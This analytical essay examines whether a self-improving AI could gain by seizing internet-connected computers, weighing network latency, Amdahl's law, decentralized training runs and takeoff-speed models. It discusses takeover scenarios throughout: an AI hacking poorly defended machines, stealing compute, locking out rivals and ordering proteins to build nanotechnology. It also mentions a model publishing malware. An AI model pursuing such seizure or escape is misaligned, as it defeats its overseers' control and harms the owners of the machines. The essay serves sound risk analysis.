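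S also depends on what counts as a step. Sandberg's paper gives the internet an S of only about 3, because he assumed that signals travel at nearly the speed of light and apparently that a step takes one millisecond, like a neuron's. With the measured delay of 100 milliseconds, the same step gives an S of 100. The figure of 100 million applies to a program whose parts must exchange data at every tick of the processor, and few programs work that way. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that S alone gives no indication of how much the delay would reduce intelligence.

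Sandberg notes that the brain acts as a whole only over hundreds of milliseconds, while faster low-level systems handle most perception and movement independently. A human-like mind running at normal speed could therefore extend about 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it, if signals travelled at the speed of light. The most distant points on Earth are only about 20,000 kilometres apart along the surface. His later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* also proposes a hierarchy, in which each subsystem keeps itself synchronised and the subsystems exchange messages more slowly. But such a hierarchy works only if each fast subsystem fits on one machine or on machines close together. If the smallest useful part of a mind needs a thousand scattered PCs, the delays between them will slow even its fast processing.

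Low bandwidth is a separate problem from latency. A line that carries one megabit per second needs 8,000 seconds, or more than two hours, to deliver one gigabyte (8 × 10^9 bits), and a 56-kilobit modem would need about 40 hours. A delay of 100 milliseconds makes almost no difference to a transfer of this size. An AI whose parts had to exchange a gigabyte of results over modems could therefore do so every few days, but not every minute. Yudkowsky's packages had to be long computations that produced short results.

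John Marlow, another subscriber, pointed out that both sides were talking about the internet and computers of 2001. He wrote that the technology would improve, and that people could already link several basement clusters.

### How much more machines can help

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a job that has to happen in sequence limits the gain from extra processors. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel on N machines, Amdahl's law gives:

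speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose 99 percent of an AI's work can be divided perfectly among machines and the other one percent can't be divided at all. That one percent takes just as long however many machines the AI takes over, so the AI can never run more than a hundred times as fast as it would on one machine.

| Share of the work that runs in parallel | Speedup with 100 PCs | Speedup with 10 million PCs |
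|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 99 | 9,990 |

An AI that went from a hundred PCs in a basement to ten million on the internet would have a hundred thousand times as many machines. Before counting any network delay, it would run twice as fast in the middle row of the table and about a hundred times as fast in the bottom row. The gain from seizing computers therefore depends heavily on the small fraction of the program that can't run in parallel.

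Amdahl's law, however, has no peak, because under it extra machines only become useless, whereas Rogers said that they do harm. Getting his peak requires adding the time spent on coordination. If a job takes one day on one PC and divides perfectly, and a central machine spends one second on each helper, then N helpers finish the job in 86,400/N + N seconds. The job is fastest with 294 helpers, at just under ten minutes. Ten thousand helpers need almost three hours, because the central machine spends nearly all of that time dealing with them. With 86,400 helpers, the job takes a day again.

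This supports Rogers, but the position of the peak depends on how the machines are arranged. For some jobs, the machines can combine their results in pairs, up a branching tree. Ten million machines would then need only 24 rounds, and at one second a round they would finish the same job in about 24 seconds.

A mind with more machines might also take on larger problems instead of solving the old ones faster. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson raised this objection to the usual reading of Amdahl's law. If the sequential part of the work stays the same size while the parallel part grows, the sequential share shrinks and the extra machines stay useful. An AI might test a million changes to its own code in the time it once took to test a hundred. Yudkowsky's "huge number of small and fast thoughts" are a gain of this kind.

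### One larger mind or many separate ones

Rogers and Yudkowsky were mostly arguing about one mind spread over many computers. On the evening of 27 May, Robert Wasley wrote that he did not expect a single AI to inhabit the future internet, and suggested dividing a problem among several intelligent systems instead. Each would run in its own place and exchange messages with the others about the work, as people do.

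Goertzel doubted that AI minds would stay as separate as human ones. Wasley answered that different jobs and different histories of dealing with people would tend to keep them separate. Goertzel replied that AIs that learned from one another would still be a little like specialised lobes of the same brain. He said that because they could exchange the contents of their brains directly, the result would be something between an individual and a society.

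The distinction matters a great deal for P4. For the reasons Rogers gave, the internet of 2001 was poorly suited to running one larger mind that had to think quickly, but it could easily support many separate minds that communicated only now and then. Human organisations manage with much less bandwidth, since speech carries at most a few kilobits per second, which is slower than even a modem. A later version of the takeoff argument therefore has the AI copy itself onto millions of machines and become a civilisation instead of a giant brain.

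Better communication alone would not make such a civilisation vastly more effective than a human organisation. If everyone in a company could talk ten thousand times faster, they would still have to think about what they heard and wait for experimental results. A million copies of a mediocre programmer could test many ordinary ideas, but they might not find an idea that needs one exceptional programmer.

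Each separate mind also has to fit on its own machine. On Moravec's estimate of 10^14 ops, a PC of 2001 would have needed about 270 years to do one day of human thinking, and it had far too little memory to hold the mind. So the many-minds version of P4 works only if a strong form of P1 is true, in which a capable mind runs on a single PC. If an AI needed seized machines because one cluster could not hold it, the scenario would depend on the harder version of P4, in which one mind runs across many machines.

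### Training a model over the internet

Nobody could test this properly in 2001, but engineers have since done so with the large neural networks behind current AI, the kind of program Yudkowsky told Rogers not to picture.

Training a language model normally requires constant communication between chips. They process a batch of text, work out how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned), and share the adjustments with one another before starting the next batch. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI calculated that using the same procedure over home connections, with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, it would take 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it in a data centre in less than two months.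 Rogers's warning that a day's work might take years, if anything, understates the slowdown from using the standard method unchanged over the internet.

In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each site independently trains its own copy of the model for many steps on its own share of the text. The sites then average their changes, and all of them continue from the average. If they do this every H steps, they communicate about H times less often than if they did it after every step. According to Epoch AI, Douillard and colleagues could set H to 500 with only a small loss in quality. The method closely resembles Yudkowsky's idea of packages that split off and meet again later.

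*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo? (2026)* explains that the copies drift apart while they train alone, and the longer they do so, the less their average resembles what closely synchronised training would have produced.

Four runs show how far people have taken this.

| Run | Parameters | What the run did | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Trained from scratch on 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100 chips each |
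| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Further training of an existing model | More than 800 machines |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Trained from scratch on 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 sites at once, with at least 8 B200 chips each |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | Trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

(A token is a word or a piece of one.)

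Clark (2025), in *Import AI 409*, reports that the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1 in December 2024. Its sites trained alone for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 8.3 minutes, so the chips were working about 82 percent of the time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that alternated 20 minutes of training with an average of 70 seconds of communication, which kept the chips busy 94.5 percent of the time. The paper, published in March 2026, called it the largest run of its kind.

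The sites reduced the data they sent by exchanging changes to the model only once every 30 training steps and by compressing them. From each block of 4,096 changes, a site sent only the 64 largest, rounded to two bits each. It stored what it left out and added this to the next round, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. Compression made each message more than 146 times smaller. Combined with the 30-step interval, it let the sites send about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged everything at every step.

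The model was decent but not outstanding. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023 on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 percent, compared with Llama's 84.3 percent. Lidin and colleagues note that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the data and training recipes differed.

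This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's side. He had said that packets of mind on the internet might be isolated for "millions, billions, or even trillions of ticks", and that nobody could say how much this would matter. A chip running at one or two billion cycles per second completes more than a trillion in a 20-minute round, yet this isolation matters surprisingly little for training a language model. If a whole round counts as one step, S falls to 70 seconds divided by 20 minutes, or about 0.06, which is lower than the brain's.

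The participants resemble Marlow's linked basement clusters more than a network of hijacked PCs, though. Each had a server that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and on average about 17 contributed to a round. Their assumed upload speed of 110 megabits per second was also about 2,000 times the maximum download speed of a modem in 2001.

Whether the run was one mind or many is also debatable. Every site had a complete copy of the model, and the copies studied different texts and then pooled what they had learned. This fits Goertzel's idea of minds that exchange the contents of their brains fairly well. INTELLECT-2 was closer to a group of separate workers. Some machines wrote out attempts at problems, and others used the scores from those attempts to improve the model. The workers could use a version a few steps out of date, so the network gave up some integrity in Rogers's sense without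 much harm. Goertzel had proposed a similar division of labour in 2001, in which remote PCs tried out procedures and a central server helped to judge them.

### Whether performance peaks

Rogers predicted that performance would eventually decline as machines joined. In DiLoCo, quality falls as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI interprets the research as showing that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to reach the same result. They would still do about 1,700 times the useful work of one site, so this effect would bring diminishing returns but not the decline Rogers predicted. The extrapolation goes far beyond anything people have tried.

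Slow links can reduce the useful work of many machines to that of a few. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo (2026)* trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters at the low bandwidths expected on the public internet. In one setting, with 8 workers exchanging results every 100 steps, the chips were working 36 percent of the time. With 16 workers sharing the same batch of text, this fell to 21 percent. Doubling the number of workers therefore raised useful computation only from the equivalent of 2.9 full-time workers to 3.4.

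When the experimenters also doubled the batch, so that each of the 16 workers had as much to do between exchanges as before, the chips were working 34 percent of the time. As Gustafson argued, more machines help if there is more work for each of them, but the model learns less per token from larger batches. Waiting longer between exchanges has a similar drawback. With 1,000 steps between exchanges, the eight workers were busy 85 percent of the time, but the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among, so lower is better) rose from 18.7 to 28.2. Rogers was right that the network imposes a trade-off, and engineers can choose only whether to accept idle chips, less learning per token or higher perplexity.

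He was probably wrong that harder problems always make the peak come earlier. One can also split a model by giving each machine a few of its layers and having it pass its results to the next machine. According to Epoch AI, this method works better for larger models. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data the machines have to send but quadruples the computing they do, so they spend a smaller share of their time communicating.

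Pluralis-8B used this approach, and it is the closest of the four runs to one mind across many PCs, since no contributor needed to hold the whole model. *Agora (2026)* reports that compression shrank the signals between stages about a hundredfold, and that over 40 days the model learned at nearly the same rate as a reference model trained in one place, even though machines kept failing. Volunteers had already trained smaller models in a similar way. *Unextractable Protocol Models (2026)* mentions a community that used consumer hardware to finish a run in 22 days that would have taken more than three months on a standard server with eight graphics chips.

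### The gap to the largest models

Training runs over the internet are small by current standards. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. A standard rule of thumb, six FLOP per parameter per token, puts Covenant-72B within that range, at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

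Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with about fivefold for the largest training runs overall. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI did not expect this to happen before 2030 because gathering enough chips would be hard, though it thought bandwidth was unlikely to be the limit soon. Folding@home running at its peak rate for 100 days would provide about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model like GPT-4 but not the largest models of 2025.

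That moves the difficulty away from P4. Rogers thought the machines would be useless to an AI that had them. Epoch AI thinks a network could use them fairly well but would struggle to collect them. An AI could try to collect them by the means already described.

Companies with enough money still build data centres, which is roughly the market evidence Rogers would have looked for. They have also considered training one model across several data centres, but for other reasons. *Distributed and Decentralised Training (2025)* distinguishes this from community training over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run that would span a dozen sites and use 10 gigawatts in total, more than a company can easily get in one place. Dedicated fibre would connect the sites, so the result is little evidence about home PCs.

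Even data centres face the kind of limit Rogers described. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with present technology, a three-month training run larger than about 2 × 10^28 FLOP would spend most of its time moving data. Rogers was right that distributed systems do not scale forever, but the limit is far beyond anything a basement cluster could reach.

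### Running a large model on home machines

Running a finished model also takes a lot of memory. Even at four bits per parameter, a model with 671 billion parameters takes up about 336 gigabytes. A good gaming graphics card has 16 gigabytes of memory and the largest consumer cards have about 32, so a single copy of the model would need at least 21 good gaming cards. Covenant-72B would need about 36 gigabytes at the same precision, slightly too much for even the largest consumer card. Smaller models do fit on one card, but they are generally less capable.

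If the AI splits one copy across 21 homes, each new token has to pass through all of them in turn. At 100 milliseconds per link, this takes 2.1 seconds plus computing time. An answer of 1,000 tokens, about 750 words, takes 35 minutes. If the homes are in the same region and the delay is 20 milliseconds per link, the same answer takes seven minutes. Adding more homes doesn't speed it up, because the model cannot start on the next token until it has finished the last one.

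While one of the 21 machines works on its part of one text, the others can work on other texts, so the group could write dozens of answers at once, each slowly. Yudkowsky's description of large, slow thoughts was accurate here, and so was Rogers's belief that a good cluster would be faster. An AI that had to respond to defenders within seconds would want to think in a data centre, but one that wanted to test thousands of ideas within a week could use the home computers.

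Finney's worry that an AI might need the net to become clever enough to use it looks less serious now. Human engineers have worked out many of the methods and published them, so an AI of ordinary skill could start from those. But the engineers also had willing contributors. Those who joined Covenant-72B did so for a reward, with hardware that met a stated minimum, and a validator scored their work and dropped bad contributions. People adjusted the training schedule when participation fell or learning began to stall. An AI on stolen PCs would have to do all of this itself, on machines of varying age and speed whose owners might switch them off at any time.

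## How the hardware assumptions set the expected speed of takeoff

Even if an AI could think with stolen PCs, the claim that the extra computing power would take it to superintelligence in days rather than decades needs a separate argument. Yudkowsky argued for that claim in two messages in May 2001. In the first, he tried to rule out a slow singularity on any hardware. In the second, two days later, he estimated how much sooner takeoff would come on the internet than on smaller machines, and his estimate made the internet much less important than it had first seemed.

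### Enough for a takeoff, or too little to matter

On 25 May, Yudkowsky put forward two possibilities, a hard takeoff or no real effect on society. This leaves out an AI that is useful, expensive to run, and unable to improve much without more machines. On Moravec's 1998 estimate, one human-level mind needed about fourteen machines like ASCI White. At the $58,000 a day that IBM's contract implies for each machine, the mind would have cost roughly $800,000 a day, or $300 million a year. A government might have paid that for a few special purposes, but nobody would have used it for bookkeeping. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, the same mind would cost about $300,000 a year after 15 years and $30,000 after 20. Employers would adopt it one occupation at a time as the price fell, so hardware prices would set the pace of a slow singularity.

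Yudkowsky answered on 27 May by repeating what he took to be his original point: "If it works for a Slow Singularity, it works for superintelligence." He thought an AI needs more ability to change society gradually than to start a hard takeoff. In his view, an AI good enough to replace accountants would already have been good enough to rewrite itself, so it would not have stayed at $300 million a year.

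So the either-or depends on the order in which an AI acquires its abilities, which facts about hardware don't determine. The either-or is plausible if programming comes naturally to an AI, as Yudkowsky believed. But if an AI can do valuable work before it can improve its own design, the middle case is possible again. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was limiting its customers' access to its models at busy times, and no hard takeoff had happened. This is evidence against the order Yudkowsky expected, though a hard takeoff could still come later.

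*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives two later definitions of takeoff speed, both of which allow for intermediate speeds. Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and called minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. A four-year doubling means growth of 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. The review also describes a current version of Yudkowsky's order of events, in which AI systems automate AI research inside a laboratory and improve greatly before the company has sold much of the systems' work.

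Seizure itself can also be treated as all or nothing. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) includes a scenario in which an AI takes off slowly by gradually getting more hardware. A footnote mentions a possible objection, that an AI able to reach more hardware than its designers intended could probably reach much of the world's hardware at once, which would make the takeoff hard. But past cases suggest that an attacker who can get into some machines can't necessarily get into most machines. Code Red reached about one internet host in 350, and the malicious software that one of Anthropic's models published ran on 15 systems.

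### A month or two apart

In the 27 May message Yudkowsky also considered the possibility that an AI would need the internet's resources to become superhuman but be unable to use them, because the delays were too long or the AI was too stupid to adapt. There would then be no Singularity until someone could buy a large enough supercomputer. He thought this unlikely because he expected software to be the main constraint.

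Yudkowsky estimated that, with smooth progress, an AI would become good enough to take off using the internet "a month or two" before it could do so on the fastest supercomputer. After another month or two, it could take off on whatever machine its programmers had developed it on. Seizing the internet would therefore bring takeoff forward by two to four months. He thought this mattered, since a few months could mean ten million lives at the current death rate, but he wrote that the Singularity itself was probably not at stake.

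If the schedule is right, the AI will take off on its own cluster by the end of the summer, so it hardly matters whether Bradbury is right about firewalls or Rogers about slow networks. The argument then depends instead on P2, the claim that software is the missing part, and on software improving very quickly once it is nearly good enough.

Yudkowsky did not say how quickly, but the machines of 2001 can be used to calculate how much the AI's software would have to improve. The 126 million internet hosts had a nominal 1.3 × 10^17 operations per second, about 18,000 times as much as ASCI White, which had about 70 times as much as a hundred PCs. To move from the internet to the supercomputer, the AI would have to halve its hardware needs about 14 times, and moving to the cluster of a hundred PCs would take about 6 more halvings.

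| Hardware needed halves every | From the internet to the supercomputer | From the supercomputer to 100 PCs |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 21 years | 9 years |
| 1 month | 14 months | 6 months |
| 4 days | 57 days | 25 days |

Only the bottom row roughly fits the schedule. Yudkowsky in effect assumed that programmers, or the AI itself, would halve the required hardware every few days. If software improved only as fast as chips do, control of the internet would bring takeoff forward by up to thirty years, or about half that if chips were improving too. P3 and P4 would then be very important.

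His schedule is easier to meet if the internet supplies far less than its nominal power. SETI@home ran at about four times the speed of ASCI White on its volunteers' computers. An AI that did no better would have to halve its computing needs only twice more to fit on the supercomputer, so one halving a month would be enough for that part of the schedule. But the AI would then gain much less computing power from the internet than he had described to Spike Jones.

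One could also read the schedule as a claim that hardware matters little. A small improvement in design might help as much as having 18,000 times as many machines, just as no number of extra processors would help a program based on the wrong idea. Progress would then be fast because each improvement helps so much. Under either reading, the AI's owners would gain about as much from two months of ordinary work as from taking over every computer on the internet.

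### From human level to molecular manufacturing

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky expected software to improve suddenly because the AI would repeatedly redesign itself. He hoped and guessed that this left very little chance of ending up with a merely human-equivalent AI.

His reason was that evolution produced human intelligence without the human brain ever redesigning itself. The curve of a self-modifying AI would have a completely different shape, and there was "no particular reason" for it to level off where evolution had. He also expected the curve to be steepest near human level, because Cro-Magnons, meaning us, are better computer programmers than Neanderthals. Human-equivalent intelligence should therefore bring a sharp rise in programming ability. (No Neanderthal ever had the chance to try.)

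The argument about plateaus is a good reason to doubt that an AI would stop exactly at human level, but it doesn't show how fast the AI would improve. Chess programs didn't stop at human level either, yet they took about thirty years to get from the level of a weak club player to Kasparov's. A self-modifying AI might improve faster, but someone has to estimate how much faster. Yudkowsky admitted that he could be wrong, in which case, he wrote, the institute would have to "grit our teeth", announce the birth of a human-equivalent AI and hope for the best.

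An AI confined to one machine can improve its code only so far before the hardware limits it. In the plan, molecular manufacturing removes this limit. Yudkowsky wanted the institute to keep a small nanotechnology laboratory in its basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesis machine, because a newly superhuman AI might have trouble renting one without attracting attention. He expected the AI to need a couple of days with this equipment to develop full molecular nanotechnology, the building of objects atom by atom, with a minimum of a couple of hours and a maximum of a couple of weeks. The resulting assemblers would quietly reproduce. He added that he was no expert on nanotechnology and could be "totally off base".

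A shortage of chips would no longer matter once the AI had molecular nanotechnology. In a later book chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that this technology could probably produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all human brains together. On Moravec's estimate, the brains of six billion people come to 6 × 10^23 ops, equal to 600 trillion desktops of 2001. The AI's first computers therefore only have to be powerful enough for it to produce a working design for an assembler. Someone could hold this view and be unconcerned about hardware without believing that a hundred PCs are enough for a superintelligence.

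The email of 25 May describes a more specific route. Companies would already synthesise DNA to order and turn a DNA sequence into protein, so an AI that had "cracked" protein folding could design and order proteins that work as tiny machines. Yudkowsky allowed three or four days for this, with delivery by FedEx, and called the scenario slightly but not extremely optimistic. His later versions kept almost the same timing. The book chapter allows about a week, and a 2013 report mentions laboratories with a 72-hour turnaround.

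AlphaFold has since solved much of the folding problem, but nobody had built molecular assemblers within six years. This is fair evidence that folding was not the only obstacle. It is not decisive, because predicting the shape of a natural protein is easier than designing a new one that builds things, and the people using AlphaFold are not superintelligent. If assemblers take years of laboratory work even for a very intelligent designer, the AI has to run on existing chips during those years, so the amount of hardware it starts with matters much more.

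### A jump and a growth rate

Yudkowsky's book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008, draft completed in 2006) lists recursive self-improvement and a purchase of hardware as separate reasons why an AI might suddenly become much more intelligent. People often conflate the two. In the chapter's example of a hardware purchase, someone demonstrates a promising AI prototype, attracts $100 million of investment, and buys a thousand times as much supercomputing power.

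He doubted that this would make the AI anything like a thousand times as intelligent, but he did not trust that doubt because he had no calculation to support it. As evidence, he noted that humans have brains three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with six times the prefrontal cortex. He inferred that software matters more than hardware, and that a small increase in hardware can support a large improvement in software. The comparison can't separate the effects of hardware and software very well, because evolution enlarged the brain and reorganised it over the same few million years.

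A toy model makes the difference between a jump and a rate easier to see. A thousandfold gain in hardware is ten doublings, which the AI's owners could otherwise get by waiting 15 years, at 18 months each. Suppose that

ability = software quality × √hardware

The assumption that ability grows with the square root of hardware is a guess, chosen to lie between Sandberg's assumption that ability is proportional to hardware and the possibility that extra hardware adds almost nothing. If it is right, a thousand times the hardware makes the AI about 32 times as able. To repeat that gain, the AI would need a thousand times as many machines again, and it couldn't find that many if it had already taken most of the internet.

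How fast the AI improves after the jump depends on who improves its software. Suppose that software quality doubles every year before the jump. If human programmers keep working at their old speed, a 32-fold jump puts the AI five years ahead of schedule, but its ability then goes back to doubling once a year.

If the AI does the research itself, and does it 32 times as fast, the next doubling takes 11 days. The time each later doubling takes depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. The table shows three cases.

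| Work needed for each doubling | First doubling after the jump | Sixth doubling | Sixth doubling if there had been no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last one | 11 days | 9 hours | 11 days |
| Twice the last one | 11 days | 11 days | 1 year |
| Four times the last one | 11 days | 1 year | 32 years |

If improvements never get harder, the AI completes the infinite series of doublings in 23 days, which is a hard takeoff. Without any extra hardware it would still finish in two years, because in this case most of the acceleration comes from the AI's own research. If each doubling takes four times the work of the last, the AI completes five doublings in just under a year and then slows down. Its owners could easily mistake the start of this impressive burst for a hard takeoff.

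The extra hardware matters most when each doubling of the AI's ability takes twice as much work as the last. The AI then doubles in ability every 11 days while it keeps the machines, and once a year if it loses them. P3 and P4 are therefore much more important if this case is realistic than if improvements stay easy, as Yudkowsky more or less expected.

*Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the computer industry is close to this middle case. ("Foom" is slang for a hard takeoff.) Each generation of computers helps to design the next, but designing the next one in the same time takes twice the computing power. These effects cancel out, so progress stays steady. Even then, a hardware jump would speed up progress if the designers were limited by computing power.

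By contrast, *Why AI may not foom*, another LessWrong post, describes the risk that the first successful AGI will quickly hack many of the computers on the internet, and supposes that the additional computing power would lead directly to superintelligence, because the AGI would use it to improve itself. That follows if improvements stay easy to find. If they get harder to find as quickly as in the bottom row, the AGI's research slows down despite the many computers it has seized.

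The model also treats ability as a single number, though extra hardware may make an AI faster without making it smarter. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) argues that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. If a mind and everything around it speed up by the same factor, their interactions stay the same. If only the mind speeds up, it can put more thought into each decision in the same amount of outside time. An AI on seized machines would gain this advantage over its programmers and anyone trying to stop it, but it would still have to wait for physical steps such as the FedEx delivery.

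### Room for experiments

Bradbury objects that an AI with the computing power of one human has no capacity to spare for testing altered copies of itself. Suppose the AI tests each change by running an altered copy for one day at human speed, and one change in a thousand makes it one percent better. With one human-equivalent of hardware, it would find an improvement every thousand days and have no time left for anything else. Doubling its ability would take 70 such improvements, or about 190 years. With a thousand human-equivalents, it would take 70 days.

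Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to understand its own design, so its guesses would succeed far more often than one time in a thousand. It could also test many changes, such as a new sorting routine, on a small part of itself, without using a day of thought from the whole mind. If the average test takes one minute instead of a day, the AI with one human-equivalent doubles its ability in 49 days, even if only one guess in a thousand succeeds. Tests this short are realistic for improvements to a compiler, but less realistic for a change meant to make the AI better at long research projects, because the obvious test is a long research project.

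Bradbury's objection therefore makes hardware more important to the speed of takeoff than it is on Yudkowsky's schedule. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) gives a similar account of ordinary research. Better hardware improves or speeds up a given program, and it also lets researchers run more experiments, and a wider range of them, in the same time, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. If experiments are the limit on an AI's progress, a thousand times as many machines could give it both a jump and a faster rate of improvement. Bradbury did not think the AI could get the machines, but his argument implies that they would be very useful to it.

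### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the speed of takeoff with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. Most concern economic growth and the history of innovation, but Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much one project can gain from a sudden supply of computers.

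In his post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a cluster of a thousand processors that is still improving itself, but so slowly that the changes it already has in mind will take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. He thought this might take only patient, fairly low-grade reasoning about a lot of machine code. Seizing computers is decisive in this scenario, unlike in his 2001 schedule, because software is no longer the main constraint and extra machines turn a stalled AI into a dangerous one.

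The toy model suggests how much the speed of takeoff depends on the returns to hardware. If the AI captured as many machines as Code Red did, it would have about 360 times as much computing power. The fifty years would shrink to seven weeks if its work divided perfectly among the machines, but only to two years and eight months if its speed rose as the square root of the hardware. The slower case is still a drastic change, but it would give people time to notice and respond.

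In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the debate, Yudkowsky treated computing power as less valuable to a designer. He asked what would happen to Moore's law if Intel's engineers had computers ten years behind or ahead of their time, and guessed that the doubling time might become nineteen or seventeen months instead of eighteen. Computing power grows roughly a hundredfold in ten years, so on this guess a hundred times the power makes chip design about six percent faster.

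The two examples are consistent, because Intel's engineers don't think with the computers on their desks. Faster computers speed up their simulations but not the rest of their work, while an AI on a faster computer also thinks faster. Even an AI, though, would have to wait for some things that faster processors can't speed up, such as the manufacture of test chips. The more of its work consists of such waiting, the more its situation resembles the engineers'.

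Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools, but his skilled team did not become radically productive by trying to use them that way. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson thought that even a look at modern tools would probably not have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones. Hanson asked why a small group of AI minds should succeed where such a team had not.

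If he is right, a small project that seizes computers has acquired the wrong resource. Yudkowsky could reply that enough copies of an AI would form a community of their own. On Moravec's estimate, though, the entire internet in 2001 could have run only about 1,260 human-level minds, far fewer than the number of people who worked at Microsoft. The reply gets stronger as hardware gets cheaper. It would have been much stronger in 2015, when AI Impacts' figures imply enough computing power for millions of minds on the same estimate.

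Hanson also listed conditions under which one competitor ends up far ahead of the rest. One was "Grab It First", in which a resource is worth much more than what it takes to seize and defend it, so whoever takes it first gains a further advantage. Yudkowsky added that an AI that takes over the internet's poorly defended computing power may then defend it against other AIs, whereas any number of groups can use a good design unless a patent prevents it. Hanson added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to his list but remained unpersuaded on the main point, answering, "I don't see that AIs have more cumulative advantage than human tool teams."

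In Yudkowsky's comment, seizure matters for a reason that is absent from his message of 27 May 2001. If rival projects are all within a few months of takeoff, taking over the internet hardly changes when superintelligence arrives, but it may determine which project produces it. The first AI takes the machines, closes the security holes it used to get in, and leaves its rivals with only the hardware they own. This works only if the machines are useful for running an AI. If takeoff on a single cluster follows two to four months later, the leader must also be able to use its advantage within that time.

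### Growth without new factories

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the disagreement more precisely. He compared what an AI gains by putting work into better algorithms, faster computers or more computing power with the neutrons in a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of further atoms split as a result of each split. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

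In 1942 Enrico Fermi's first reactor reached a neutron multiplication factor, k, of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6 percent of neutrons that arrive late, from the breakdown of fission fragments. If prompt neutrons, which appear at once, had produced the same k alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the same total return can produce growth rates that differ by a factor of about a thousand, depending on how long the return takes to arrive. Yudkowsky said he meant the reactor only as a simple starting point, not as evidence about AI.

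In his hard takeoff scenario, the AI is "prompt critical". It rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to orders of magnitude more hardware, and neither requires waiting for a new chip factory. By the time these quick gains run out, it is intelligent enough to solve protein structure prediction, and it orders its first molecular machines by email. He added that it might make sense for the AI "to steal poorly defended computing resources", depending on its preferences and abilities. He had credited nearly the same phrase to Leitl and Peterson twelve years before.

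Chip factories correspond to the late neutrons. They take years to build, so an AI that needs new chips for each round of improvement can grow only as fast as factories are built, even if every round yields a large improvement. Existing machines let it grow faster until it has used them all. In this version, hardware affects the speed of takeoff mainly by determining how far an AI can get before it has to wait for a factory. An overhang of 1,000 allows about ten doublings in the number of copies, compared with none for an overhang of 1.

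Yudkowsky also described a scenario in which k is barely above 1. He attributed the general view behind it to Hanson, who had not confirmed the description. The first AIs are expensive and do only a small part of the world's mental work. As they get cheaper, their share increases, and economic growth gradually speeds up until the world economy takes between a month and a year to double. The either-or of May 2001 omitted this case, in which a useful AI spreads as fast as people can afford to run it. Growth ends up fast, but the transition would give people some chance to react.

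In a third scenario, k is below 1 and extra hardware adds almost nothing. Yudkowsky supposed that an AI's return might be only the logarithm of the work it invests. With logarithms to base 10, a thousand units of work return 3 units. Adding those 3 to the next investment raises the return to about 3.001, so self-improvement stops almost immediately. A thousand times as many machines would raise the return only from 3 to 6. In such a world, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one, and would not be worth the cost of running.

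Yudkowsky based his argument for the hard takeoff mainly on evolution. Human ancestors did not need exponentially more time for each major gain in intelligence, and they made those gains without being able to enlarge or rewrite their own brains. This is some evidence against the logarithmic case. It is less help in choosing between the other two, because evolution was not limited by the cost of processors. How long an AI could keep growing before it had to wait for new chips would depend on what it costs to build and run, and on how many suitable machines were already doing the same work.

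## What deep learning costs, and what that does to the argument

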